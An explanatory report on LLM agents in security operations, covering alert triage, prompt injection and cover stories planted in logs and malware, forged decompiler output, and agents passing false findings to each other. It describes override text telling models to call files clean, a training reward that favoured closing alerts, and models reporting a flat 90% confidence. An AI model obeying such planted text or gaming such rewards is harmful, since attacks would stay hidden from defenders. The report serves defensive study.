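The policy check is deterministic code that controls whether a model's proposed decision takes effect. Here it let the model close an alert only if the model was at least 90% confident and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. With the check, six of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had hidden stayed visible, but 4.6 more false alarms a day got through.

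### Cover stories

Those losses occurred without an attacker deceiving the models. Canale then tested what planted text would add and found that fixed instructions had little effect. With instructions in every writable field of each attack's events, flash-lite closed one case because of the text but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none.

An adaptive attacker, which revises its attack in response to the defence, did much better. Canale tested this on 46 attacks in which the attacker could write at least one field. Another copy of flash-lite wrote text for those fields, received only the triage model's verdict and tried again. The text that worked was a cover story, such as a claim that the activity was approved maintenance or a routine health check.

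Flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 cases without any planted text. Of the other 27, it closed 22% after one attempt, 37% within four and 56% within eight. In total, the attacker could get 34 of the 46 cases (74%) closed. The policy check reduced the success rate on the 27 cases from 56% to 30%. The attack worked less often on Gemini 4, which closed four of 28 cases without planted text and 17% of the rest after one attempt, with no further successes within four. The check reduced that 17% to 8%.

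These attempts were clearly not independent. If each had an independent 22% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed about 86% of the time, well above the 56% that Canale observed. Some attacks seem hard to explain away with any story, while others need only one plausible sentence. An attacker who can choose among several ways in would presumably favour those that are easy to explain away.

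Canale's attacker could see every verdict, which a real attacker may not be able to do. More than 80% of its attempts ended with the triage model classifying the case as malicious. In a live SOC, analysts would receive alerts from those failed attempts, unless the attacker had first practised on a private copy of the agent.

Canale prompted the triage model to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. This does not protect against false data. The model has to base its verdict on the data, including the reason someone gives for using emergency access. If that reason is false, the model can follow its prompt perfectly and still be wrong. Canale also had to explain in the prompt that legitimate maintenance, backups and incident response can look suspicious, because the model would otherwise raise too many false alarms, but a good cover story describes the same kind of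 work.

Filters that look for instructions also miss cover stories, but these false claims do not always mislead a model. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment by Thornton in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. This may be because a reviewer can inspect the code itself, whereas a log entry may contain nothing to disprove a claim of approval.

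A better test is whether a record outside the attacker's control supports the benign explanation. If a log mentions a maintenance ticket, the agent can look it up and check that it covers this account, machine and time. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any benign verdict. Ordinary code could then reject a verdict that rests only on attacker-controlled fields, although they did not test this. This defense would fail if the attacker could also create tickets.

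### Limiting what the model may close

Canale's remedy gives the model less to decide. It starts by combining signals before any language model sees them. Each detector produces a signal with a score s, and the software discounts the score according to f, the number of times a day that the rule fires. The resulting weight is w = s / (1 + f/10). The software keeps a risk score r for each account, machine or service, and every new signal updates it:

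r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

The risk score halves every six hours if nothing else happens. An alert appears when the score reaches 0.7 and either two signals agree or one has a weight of at least 0.5.

This example uses invented scores and ignores the decay. In the mailbox intrusion, the detection rule for failed sign-ins has a score of 0.9 and fires 20 times a day, so its weight is 0.3. The detection rule for odd mailbox rules scores 0.8 and fires twice a day, so its weight is about 0.67. Together they give the account a risk of 1 − (0.7 × 0.33), or about 0.77, which is enough for an alert. If a sign-in from an unknown device then adds a weight of 0.6, the risk rises to about 0.91. Giving the mailbox rule an innocent name would not lower the attacker's risk score, because the calculation does not use the name.

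The software also links accounts, devices and services that appear in the same events. When a signal concerns one of them, the software passes 40% of the signal's weight to those linked to it. It does not pass risk through anything linked to more than 150 others, because a busy shared service would otherwise spread risk too widely. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, these links raised recall from 0.62 to 0.81 on attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems.

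Next, the pipeline decides which alerts the model may judge. Severe signals from rules that rarely fire go straight to analysts, as do alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9. The model judges the remaining alerts. The policy check lets it close an alert only if its verdict is benign and its confidence is at least 90%, and all other alerts go to a person.

Across three worlds, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 would reach analysts regardless of the model's answer, so the model could suppress only the other 25.

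| Worlds | Model | Attacks detected | Left to the model | Erased | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | None | 127 of 209 | n/a | n/a | 17.8 |
| First three | Gemini 4 | 127 of 209 | 25 | 0 | 5.8 |
| First three | Flash-lite | 127 of 209 | 25 | 1 | 11.1 |
| Three fresh worlds | Gemini 4 | 128 of 216 | 23 | 4 | 5.8 |

In the first three worlds, Gemini 4 still mistakenly closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but every one of those attacks had another alert that remained open. Much of the protection therefore came from having more than one alert per attack. In the one world where Canale directly compared two versions of the signal-combining software, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks visible when it triaged alerts from the simpler version and 67% with the linked version, with 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases.

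The policy check kept four attacks visible across the three worlds. Sending high-risk alerts to people before calling the model cut model calls by 19% and avoided a delay on the most urgent alerts. It changed no outcomes, because the policy check would have stopped the model from closing those alerts anyway.

Redundancy creates more work for analysts. The pipeline opens 4.3 case files for each attack it detects, because evidence spreads to every account and machine involved. Canale suggests merging related alerts into a single incident, which would reduce that work. But if the model could then close the whole incident, a single wrong verdict could hide the attack. It seems safer to merge alerts only after triage, or to keep merged incidents out of the model's control.

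The adaptive attacker also did worse against this pipeline. Only eight of the 25 attacks left to the model had a field the attacker could write to. The attacker tried seven of these and erased none, although it got the targeted alert closed in two. Gemini 4 had previously kept the eighth open, but closed it without planted text when Canale ran it again. Seven attacks are too few to establish a low success rate.

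The fresh worlds are a better test because Canale generated them after finalizing the design. In them, Gemini 4 erased four of the 23 attacks left to it, and overall recall was 0.57, compared with 0.61 in the first three worlds. The pipeline greatly reduces how many attacks a model can erase, but it does not make the model's judgement reliable.

The detectors are a larger weakness. Canale tuned the detectors' rules on 16 types of attack and held out the other ten. In the first three worlds, the pipeline found 113 of 128 attacks of the 16 tuned types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the held-out types (17%). Gemini 4 changed neither figure. The detectors never raised alerts for most of the held-out attacks, so no triage policy could have kept those attacks visible.

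Some of these gaps are easy to close once someone notices them. Most detectors missed bulk copying that appeared in only one log. A detector that tracked the normal volume for each account, table and hour of the day found 29 of 39 such cases without adding false alarms, though Canale wrote it after seeing the gap. Ordinary changes can also create gaps. When the company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the fact that a program was new no longer helped identify attacks, and recall on attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 0.70 to 0.05. A file classifier raised recall to 0.95, but produced 57 or more false alarms a day when the harmless programs came from unfamiliar development tools.

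Detection also got worse with scale. When the number of people and the amount of traffic grew tenfold, one of the better pipelines found only 32% of attacks within the limit of ten false alarms a day, down from 62%. The obstacle was analysts' limited attention rather than computing cost, since there were ten times as many harmless events that could raise false alarms.

Results were much weaker on real logs than in simulation. Canale ran the detectors on 58 days of sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include 169 labelled attacks by a testing team. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, only one alert found any of this activity. The records come from a single system, so the software had little to combine. A SOC with incomplete logs should not expect results as good as the simulated ones.

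Canale also simulated letting the model's verdicts trigger containment. This contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, whereas human review of every alert contained 32 in a median of 28.7 minutes. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless activity. Attacks whose alerts the model wrongly closed were not contained, so its speed helped only with those it recognised.

### A training reward that favoured closing alerts

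An organisation that can't send its logs to an outside provider might train its own small model. Canale did this with Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, using supervised training on labelled alerts and then group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

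The reward for each verdict depended on whether the alert was a real attack. If p is the probability that it was, the expected rewards are as follows, ignoring some smaller terms for citing the right evidence.

| Verdict | Reward if an attack | Reward if a false alarm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, so close it | −1 | +1 | 1 − 2p |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5p |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 | 1.5p − 0.5 |

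Closing the alert has a higher expected reward than sending it for review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, which simplifies to p < 0.4. Throughout that range, closing also has a higher expected reward than calling the alert malicious. With a 30% chance of an attack (p = 0.3), closing averages 0.4 and review only 0.15. The reward therefore encourages the agent to close an alert with a 30% chance of being real, which few SOC managers would want.

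The trained models' results largely matched this calculation. Canale kept some attack types out of training and tested the models on 83 alerts about them. After one round of supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of these alerts. All six GRPO runs that started from this model raised that rate, to between 43% and 86%. On familiar attack types, the rate rose from 11% to between 14% and 34%. A second round of supervised training instead lowered it to 13% on unfamiliar types and 2% on familiar ones.

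This does not prove that the reward was the cause. Every trained model reported 90% confidence in every answer, so Canale could not see the model's actual estimate of how likely an attack was. GRPO also had the opposite effect in a separate run that trained on all attack types, cutting wrongful closures from 27% to 16%.

Raising the penalty for wrongly closing an attack is one way to discourage it. With a penalty of c, closing an alert is the better choice only when the probability of attack is below 1/(1.5 + c). A penalty of 5 lowers this threshold to about 15%, and a SOC that wants to close alerts only below a 1% chance of attack would need a penalty of 98.5. When Canale tried a penalty of 5 in two runs, wrongful closures of unfamiliar attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one but rose from 68% to 70% in the other. This is partly because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers.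 If a group contains only closures and requests for review, the rescaling cancels any increase in the gap between their rewards.

The uniform 90% confidence was also a problem because it always satisfied the policy check. When Canale ran the small models in the full pipeline, the model with one round of supervised training erased 15 of the 25 attacks left to it. A version with GRPO erased four. The model with two rounds of supervised training erased none and raised 10.2 false alarms a day. Canale recommends calculating confidence outside the model's text, for instance from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, and calibrating it on alerts the model has not seen. A SOC should check that the reported confidence varies before using it to decide what the agent may close.

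### Investigating before dismissal

Canale's policy limits what a model can close but does little to improve the investigation behind each verdict. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues worked on improving the investigation in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026). They replayed four days of recorded company logs, including one attack campaign, and gave agents 1,247 alerts to investigate through a live SIEM, 225 of which concerned the attack. All the agents in the main comparison used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

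Agents organised in each of five common ways missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. One cause was that the agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing had happened, when it may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or period. An agent that chose each search after seeing the previous result dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned a record.

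Asking agents to review their own work made their decisions less accurate. One review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although a dismissed alert may get no further scrutiny.

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to address these failures. One agent plans the searches, and ordinary software runs them and records the results in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The ledger distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run. The planning agent must then commit to a verdict and cite entries that support it. A second agent sees the evidence and the verdict, but not the private reasoning behind it, and looks for contradictions or missing information. A third agent acts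 as judge and can dismiss an alert only with positive evidence of harmless activity or a sufficiently complete search. It can also ask for another round of investigation.

AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Of the alerts it dismissed, 99.3% were harmless. It made 4.8 searches on average before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents, so a SOC with 4,500 alerts a day would pay almost $500 a day.

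The three agents may not all be necessary. On a subset of 300 alerts, the planning agent alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system (92.6%), using less than a fifth as much text. The other two agents mainly reduced false alarms. In the main test, the judge overruled the planning agent 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the planning agent would have escalated. The experiment therefore suggests that the ledger and the planning agent's instructions were mainly responsible for keeping attacks visible, while the separate challenge and judgement saved analysts' time.

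The choice of model mattered here too. With AIDA's design unchanged, Qwen3.5 9B also caught 92.6% of the attack alerts in the subset, while Llama 3.1 8B caught 9.3%.

AIDA's 3.1% is not directly comparable with Canale's count of erased attacks because Tsegai and colleagues counted individual alerts. Two noisy kinds of web scanning produced 220 of their 225 attack alerts. AIDA missed all three alerts about another kind of scanning and one of two about an attacker gaining higher privileges. These numbers are too small to generalize from, but the rarer alerts may matter more to a SOC than another hundred alerts about the same scan. In a second recorded scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 95% of the attack alerts, but there were only about 20.

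Tsegai and colleagues also did not report testing AIDA with planted evidence. Its ledger prevents an agent from rewriting what a search found, but it would preserve planted evidence along with genuine records. The rule that an agent needs positive evidence of harmless activity to dismiss an alert might even help an attacker, who could plant that evidence. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving the system access to change records and approved maintenance schedules, which could expose planted evidence if the attacker can't edit them.

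The two designs could work together. Canale's pipeline could send severe and high-risk alerts to people, AIDA could investigate the rest, and the policy check could block any dismissal not supported by a record outside the attacker's control. Neither study tested this combination, and it would still miss attacks that never triggered an alert.

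## Analysing suspicious files that contain text aimed at a model

When an agent triages alerts, it can check an attacker's words against timestamps and other records from the company's own servers. An agent that analyses a suspicious file has fewer such records, because the attacker may have written everything in the file.

### What the model reads

Suppose the attacker in the mailbox intrusion uses the stolen account to send a colleague a program disguised as an invoice viewer. The program copies saved passwords and sends them to a server. The colleague reports it, and a file-analysis agent examines it.

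A compiled program is machine code, which neither people nor models can easily read. A disassembler translates it into assembly language, a notation for the processor's individual instructions. A decompiler reconstructs approximate source code. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (Crawford, Phillips and McClure, 2026) describes an agent built around the decompiler Ghidra. The model uses Ghidra to decompile the program's main function, and the result becomes part of a conversation that the model processes in full on every turn. The model may then retrieve other functions, or a list of the readable strings in the file, before it writes a report on what the program does.

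For the fake invoice viewer, the model would read the reconstructed code, the server's address, any function names left after compilation, and the product name and version in the file's metadata. The attacker chose all of these. To steal passwords, the program must include code that reads them, but the attacker can write anything in text that doesn't affect how the program runs. In a script, this text can go in a comment. Compilers discard comments, so in a compiled program the attacker has to put the text in strings or extra sections of the file.

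A tool can report this text accurately and still mislead the model. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes who made a record from who controls its contents. If a monitoring tool records the invoice viewer sending a message, the record is good evidence that the program uses the network, but the attacker still controls the words in the message.

### Attempts in real malware

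The first documented attempt is Skynet, a Windows program that someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, in early June 2025. It contained text instructing any model that read it to abandon its task and report the file as clean. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the injection failed on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Check Point's *AI Evasion* (2025) adds that the company's own analysis agent classified the file as malicious and mentioned the injection in its report. Skynet may have been an experiment, since it looked half-finished and printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it anywhere.

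A year later, similar text appeared in a working backdoor for Apple computers. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) links the backdoor with high confidence to a cluster of North Korea-aligned activity. The backdoor contains 38 false system messages about problems such as expired credentials and insufficient memory, formatted like the markers that analysis software might put around a file's contents. The messages seem intended to make an agent abandon, shorten or refuse the analysis. If the SOC treats a failed analysis as nothing found, the attacker does not need the agent to return a "clean" verdict. SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on a model, or any case in which they misled a defender's agent.

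Some malicious software packages now contain text aimed at AI scanners. On 8 June 2026, researchers found 19 compromised packages on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, in a wave of attacks known as Hades. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) reports that one bundled file opens with instructions for a model to ignore the code below and call the package clean. According to a description quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, the opening comment also contains material about nuclear and biological weapons, which could make a model refuse to read further.

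Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* mentions a user who gave such a file to Anthropic's Fable model and found that the chat paused. Of these cases, this comes closest to showing that the attack works, but it was one informal test of a general chat product, and a paused chat is dangerous only if someone takes it to mean the file is safe.

ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that uses the same idea. A comment in the script contains a fake request about building a nuclear weapon. Markovic's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) attributes the script to Russian hackers. According to BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), public reports don't name any model or product that the comment bypassed.

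By October 2026, attempts to mislead models with planted text were common enough that Fetterman's *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (2026) surveyed them as "AI-analysis evasion". The same month, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) drew on 35,878 skills, which are add-ons that tell an agent how to do a task. None of the incident reports on Skynet, Gaslight, Hades or GuardBreaker documents a defender's agent clearing a file because of planted text, though here too the lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety.

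### When the model refuses

Experimental results are mixed on whether forbidden text causes refusals. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (April 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 with inert text that included legal threats and weapons-related strings. It reports that the text had no effect in any of seven tests, because the model recognised it as dead code or prompt injection. The model did refuse to help with readable functions that had a coherent malicious purpose, but it analysed the same kind of code in full when the code was obfuscated.

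*Acoda* (2026) reports some success against two older and much smaller models, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B. Each model analysed ten altered samples three times and refused in fewer than half of its 30 responses. The planted text contained an alarming security warning but also told the model to leave the code alone, so the refusals could have been either safety refusals or obedience to an injected instruction.

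Models also refuse some requests from defenders when no attacker has planted any text. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised defensive competition and found refusals in 12.2%. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", which are hard to avoid when discussing malware.

Zscaler advises escalating a file whenever a scanner refuses to analyse it. This prevents a refusal from letting the file through unexamined, but if file analysis had the same 12.2% refusal rate, a SOC that examined 1,000 files a day would have 122 without a verdict. An attacker could easily add more. Sending refused files to a second model, and then to tools that use no model, would leave fewer for analysts.

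### Forged tool results

Crawford and colleagues tested a subtler attack in May 2026. They planted text that imitates an earlier part of the agent's own conversation, including a false decompiler result, so that the model describes a different program. A genetic algorithm tried many wordings around the forged result, kept those that made the wrong answer most probable, and recombined them. This search requires the model's internal probabilities, so they ran it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

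The programs were harmless. One prints a greeting, but the agent reported that it prints Fibonacci numbers. Another creates a file if it doesn't already exist, but the agent reported that it adds two numbers. Both also misled GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model on which Crawford and colleagues had not run the search. GPT-OSS-120B listed the greeting among the program's strings but left it out of its conclusion. This transfer matters because an attacker often won't know which model a SOC uses. Still, these are toy programs, and an analyst who opened one would easily notice the long, odd string.

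Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, built 20 attack files and tried to detect them. A simple filter looked for the markers that separate turns in a conversation. Changing the markers' punctuation got all 20 files past the filter, but it also reduced the number of successful attacks from 20 to 8 on Qwen3-8B and from 13 to 10 on GPT-OSS-120B.

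A neural classifier did better at first. It recognised all 20 files from their lists of strings, even with the altered punctuation, but flagged only 15 of the 24 decompiled functions that contained an attack. Crawford and McClure then had the genetic algorithm optimise against the classifier as well as the model. When the classifier read the list of strings, the algorithm found text that defeated both in all 20 files. When the classifier read the decompiled code, it did so in 13 of 20. In another variant, the planted text did not appear in the list of strings but still reached the model through the decompiler. A filter should therefore read everything the model will read, though an adaptive attacker may still beat it.

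### One string counted three times

Suppose the invoice viewer has no code to encrypt files but contains a string naming a well-known ransomware family. A string extractor lists the name, a decompiler shows it inside a function, and a third tool includes it in a summary. An agent that requires several pieces of evidence before it accepts a claim may count these outputs as three, although they all come from the same string.

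Santos-Grueiro tested three related errors in July 2026. In each, a tool extracts something correctly but the system then misinterprets it. The system can treat text from the file as an instruction, repeated views of one string as corroboration, or a guess saved from an earlier analysis as an established fact. The main tests used GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on harmless programs built for the purpose.

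Two models each analysed 20 programs containing planted instructions, giving 40 cases. The models proposed the unsafe action in 35 of these cases, and in none of the 40 matching cases without the planted text. Presenting the file's text strictly as data reduced the unsafe proposals to 15. Ordinary code outside the model then checked each proposed action against a list of permitted tools and the analyst's request. It blocked all 15 unsafe actions and allowed all 40 legitimate ones.

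The result of 35 out of 40 is probably not typical. In a broader exploratory study of 11,520 calls to four models, planted text had no clear average effect on an undefended setup. In a later test with real analysis tools, neither model proposed the unsafe action in 32 attempts. The authorisation check is useful because it doesn't depend on knowing which of these results applies.

Santos-Grueiro tested two rules for accepting claims on the same draft reports. The first rule checked whether a claim had enough evidence of the right kind, and it accepted 23 of 40 false claims. The second grouped evidence that came from the same place in the file before counting it, and it accepted none. Both rules accepted all 40 true claims in a separate control set.

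Adding tools made the problem worse. When Santos-Grueiro combined the output of three analysis tools, the first rule accepted all 32 false claims, although it had accepted none in 48 drafts that used one tool each. Grouping by origin again reduced this to zero. In 16 of the 32 cases, the tools recorded different locations for the evidence, and grouping worked only after the software traced those locations to a common source. The software can't trace connections that no tool recorded.

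The final report also needed protection, because a free-text field in the model's draft repeated the false claim in all 32 cases, regardless of the outcome of the rules. Santos-Grueiro therefore generated the report with ordinary code, using only the checked claims.

### False signs of legitimacy

Malware can carry a false account of what the program is for, much like a cover story in a log. In September 2026, *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues) added such accounts to real malware. The added text presents the malware as part of a genuine security product and gives an innocent reason for each kind of suspicious behaviour. Other details in the file match the claimed product. The malicious code is unchanged and remains visible to the analyser.

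Choi and colleagues started with 50 malicious Windows files, 35 of which Gemini 2.5 Pro classified as malicious before the attack. They also altered 40 malicious Linux files. The table shows how each model classified the altered files.

| Model | Windows: benign | Windows: anything but malicious | Linux: benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 |
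| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 |

Instructions planted in the same 35 files never led Gemini to give a benign verdict. A SOC that tested its agent only with planted instructions would have concluded that the agent was safe.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called an altered file benign, but a downgrade from "malicious" to "suspicious" can still move a file down an analyst's queue. The size of this effect is uncertain because the 35 files are the ones Gemini originally called malicious, and GPT-5.5 Pro had already rated some of the malware as only suspicious without any planted text.

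A story worked best when it explained what the model could see in the file. Gemini called 40% of the Windows files benign with a vague claim that the file was an academic sample, 51% with a claim of authorised testing, and 83% with the security-product story. Hooks and screen capture are plausible in a security product. The Linux files mostly resembled software for hijacking household devices, which fits that story less well and may explain why it succeeded less often on them.

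Choi and colleagues then told Gemini to treat everything in the file as attacker-controlled and to verify any claim a file made about itself. Benign verdicts fell from 29 of 35 to 15 of 35 (the undefended figure differs by one from the table because they reran the model). The attacker had one attempt per file and did not adapt, so a persistent attacker might get more than 15 benign verdicts.

Choi and colleagues recommend that software verify such claims before the model sees them. For example, it can check whether a file has a valid digital signature and whether the signer matches the company named in the text. The model would then receive the claim labelled as verified, unverified or contradicted. Choi and colleagues did not test this approach, but it should work well against false claims that a file is a large vendor's product, and less well where much legitimate software is unsigned.

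### Scoring a model's claims by rules

Another way to limit the effect of a false story in a file is to stop the model from choosing the verdict. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) tested this on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious. Software first collected the same evidence for every model, including imported functions, strings and signature data. In the direct method, the model read the evidence and returned a verdict. In the claims method, it listed individual claims about the file, and a fixed formula turned them into a score.

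Each claim has a category with a weight w and a severity from 1 to 5, which the formula converts to a multiplier m of 0.55, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5. The score S is the sum over all claims:

S = Σ (w × m)

A file is rated benign if S is below a threshold t, suspicious from t up to 2t, and malicious at 2t or above. If the model makes no claims, the verdict is "unknown". Choi set t separately for each model on 197 other files. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, t is 2.575, so a file is rated malicious at 5.15 or above.

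The claims below are invented for the fake invoice viewer, but the weights are Choi's.

| Claim | Weight | Severity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports functions suited to stealing passwords | 2.2 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Can start itself when the computer starts | 2.0 | 3 | 2.00 |
| Contains an unfamiliar server address | 1.0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| **Total** | | | **5.50** |

Suppose the attacker plants the name of a trusted publisher in a malicious file, and the model reports it as a sign of legitimacy with severity 5. That category has a weight of −1.5, so the claim subtracts 2.25 and the verdict drops from malicious to suspicious. A second such claim brings the score to 1.0, which is benign. The attacker can therefore change the verdict without changing the formula, by influencing the claims that go into it. Code could prevent this particular trick by accepting a sign of legitimacy only after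 it has verified the file's signature.

In Choi's tests, the claims method was less accurate than the direct method for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. It was also less consistent when Choi repeated the analysis ten times, because the model often produced different claims. For five of the models, it took 1.3 to 2.3 times as long and cost 20% to 41% more, though either method cost only about $3 to $6 per 1,000 files.

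It was not clearly more robust either. Choi altered the collected evidence for 182 files in several ways and measured the change in the share of malware that raised an alert.

| Change to the evidence | Fixed rules, no model | Direct verdict | Scored claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide telltale indicators | −34.1 points | −10.0 | −29.2 |
| Add benign-looking material | 0 | −4.4 | No clear change |
| Add instructions | 0 | No clear change | No clear change |

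The results behind these averages differed widely between models. With added instructions, the claims method lost the alert on 28 of 44 malicious files when it used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on none of 64 when it used GLM-5.2. The tests made fixed changes to stored evidence, so they don't show how either method would perform against an attacker who adapts.

Scored claims let a SOC inspect and revise the decision later. Choi recomputed 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including 2,366 from two models that their provider had since withdrawn. If a SOC learned that attackers were planting false publisher names, it could set the weight for signs of legitimacy to zero and rescore every stored file without calling a model. It would still need to analyse a file again if the planted text had kept the model from reporting the malicious behaviour.

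If a SOC needs only a verdict, Choi recommends starting with the direct method. Scored claims make more sense as a record kept alongside it, particularly for files the agent would mark as safe.

### A safer procedure

No single defence in these experiments was sufficient, but several address different failures and can work together. The procedure below combines them, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

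| Step | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the analysis tools and authorise each action in code | Maintaining a list of permitted actions | False conclusions in the report |
| Label where each string came from | Adapting every tool to record origins | Shared origins that no tool recorded |
| Check claims against code or observed behaviour | Minutes per file if the program has to run | Malware that behaves while someone is watching |
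| Keep a verdict path that reads no free text | More false alarms | Malware that the path doesn't recognise |
| Escalate every missing verdict | Analysts' time | Floods of files designed to fail |

The tools should run on a disposable machine that holds no passwords and can't reach the company's network. Check Point Research warned in 2025 that some analysis setups already let a model run shell commands. Santos-Grueiro's authorisation code refuses requests for a raw shell, and for any program or network destination taken from the file. This protects the SOC's systems even when the planted text has completely misled the model.

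The labels that record where evidence came from have to stay outside the model's control. Santos-Grueiro's software gives each piece of evidence an identifier and keeps its origin in a separate table, so the model can cite evidence but can't invent a source for it. When Santos-Grueiro removed the information about shared origins from that table, the stricter rule performed no better than the simpler one. Converting the evidence into an ordinary text summary before checking it would lose the same information.

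The evidence an agent needs depends on the claim. A string is enough to show that a file contains a server's address. To show that the program can contact the server, the agent should find reachable code that uses the address, and to show that it did, someone has to run the program. Choi added observations from a 60-second run to the evidence for 20 files, and the whole analysis took about three to four minutes per file. Alerts on malicious Windows files rose from five of seven to all seven, while those on Linux files fell from six of seven to five. Running a program also fails to expose malware that detects the test environment. Skynet checked for a test environment, and Tom's Hardware reports that Hades can wipe itself when it finds one.

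Because of this, a quiet run should never count as proof that a file is harmless, and neither should a missing analysis. In Choi's main test, 11 malicious files got no verdict from any model, under either method, because the software had collected too much text from them. An attacker could cause this deliberately. Limiting the amount of text would keep the analysis running but might cut off important evidence, so the SOC should flag any file that exceeds the limit.

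The verdict path that reads no free text is the hardest part to do well. It could use verified signatures, file structure and observed behaviour. The SOC would clear a file only if both this path and the model classified it as harmless, so planted words alone could not clear it. Choi's fixed rules, although they use some strings, show how much extra work this could create for analysts. Of 297 harmless Windows programs, the rules classified 97 as benign, flagged 72 and returned "unknown" for 128, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's direct verdicts classified 289 as benign. Requiring both to agree would therefore leave at least 200 harmless programs for analysts. On Linux, the rules classified only 49 of 300 harmless programs as benign and flagged none of the 298 malicious ones, so they would have added a great deal of work without identifying any malware.

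A simple statistical classifier looked much better. It used only the processor type, file size, randomness of the bytes, and whether the file was packed (compressed or encrypted to hide its contents) or signed. Its accuracy, averaged over malicious and harmless files, was 93.6% on Windows and 88.8% on Linux, close to that of the models' direct verdicts. But 88% of the 32-bit Windows programs in Choi's collection were malicious, compared with 14% of the 64-bit ones, so much of this accuracy probably reflects how the collection was assembled. A SOC would have to train and test such a classifier on its own files.

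Attackers can change a file's structure too. When Choi and colleagues added their false product story to the 50 Windows files, Windows Defender stopped detecting ten of the 39 it had previously caught. Defender doesn't interpret the story, so the added data itself must have interfered with detection. A change meant for the model can also cause a conventional scanner to miss malware, so a SOC that relies on both should test them on the same altered files.

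## Protecting memory, tools and messages between agents

In some defensive systems, one agent triages alerts, another investigates and a third responds. Each relies on text that another agent wrote, so an attacker who misleads the first may not need to reach the others. Xu and colleagues found that research on these interactions is still exploratory, while defences for a single model are well established.

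### One false finding, three agents

Suppose the attacker in the mailbox intrusion gives the mailbox rule a name that suggests a mail migration. The triage agent isn't confident enough to close the alert, so it passes the case on and writes in its summary that the sign-ins probably belong to the migration. The investigator searches for the network address behind the sign-ins and finds that it was also used to sign in to two other accounts. The attacker has stolen those too, but the investigator takes the sign-ins for more migration traffic. It saves a note in the team's shared memory that the address belongs to the migration. The response agent, the only one that can change detection rules, reads the note and adds the address to a list of exceptions, so the SOC gets no more alerts about it.

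Every agent followed its instructions. The claim began as text in an attacker-controlled field, then became another agent's finding, a stored fact, and finally a change to the SOC's configuration. It gained influence at each step while the record of its origin disappeared. The response agent never saw the name of the mailbox rule, so it had no reason to doubt the note. A false finding about the payroll server could lead the response agent to take payroll offline in the same way.

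An attacker does not need access to the agents' internal messages to reach other agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that a compromised agent relays the attacker's text through its normal communications.

Bhardwaj, Godika and Loonker (2025), in *MALCDF*, built a team of four defensive agents that detect threats, add threat intelligence, propose a response and write a report. The agents exchange encrypted messages in a shared vocabulary, and a coordinator looks for consensus. On 50 network records, 17 of them attacks, the team found 15 attacks and raised three false alarms, while a single agent found ten and raised four. The test was small, and the published counts for another baseline add up to 51 records, not 50.

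Bhardwaj and colleagues report no attacks on MALCDF's own agents, so its 90% accuracy doesn't measure how well the agents would cope if one of them were misled. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or forging messages, but a false summary from the triage agent would still reach the other agents intact. The agents also check each other's outputs, but all four use Llama 3.3 70B and may make the same mistakes.

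### How malicious instructions spread

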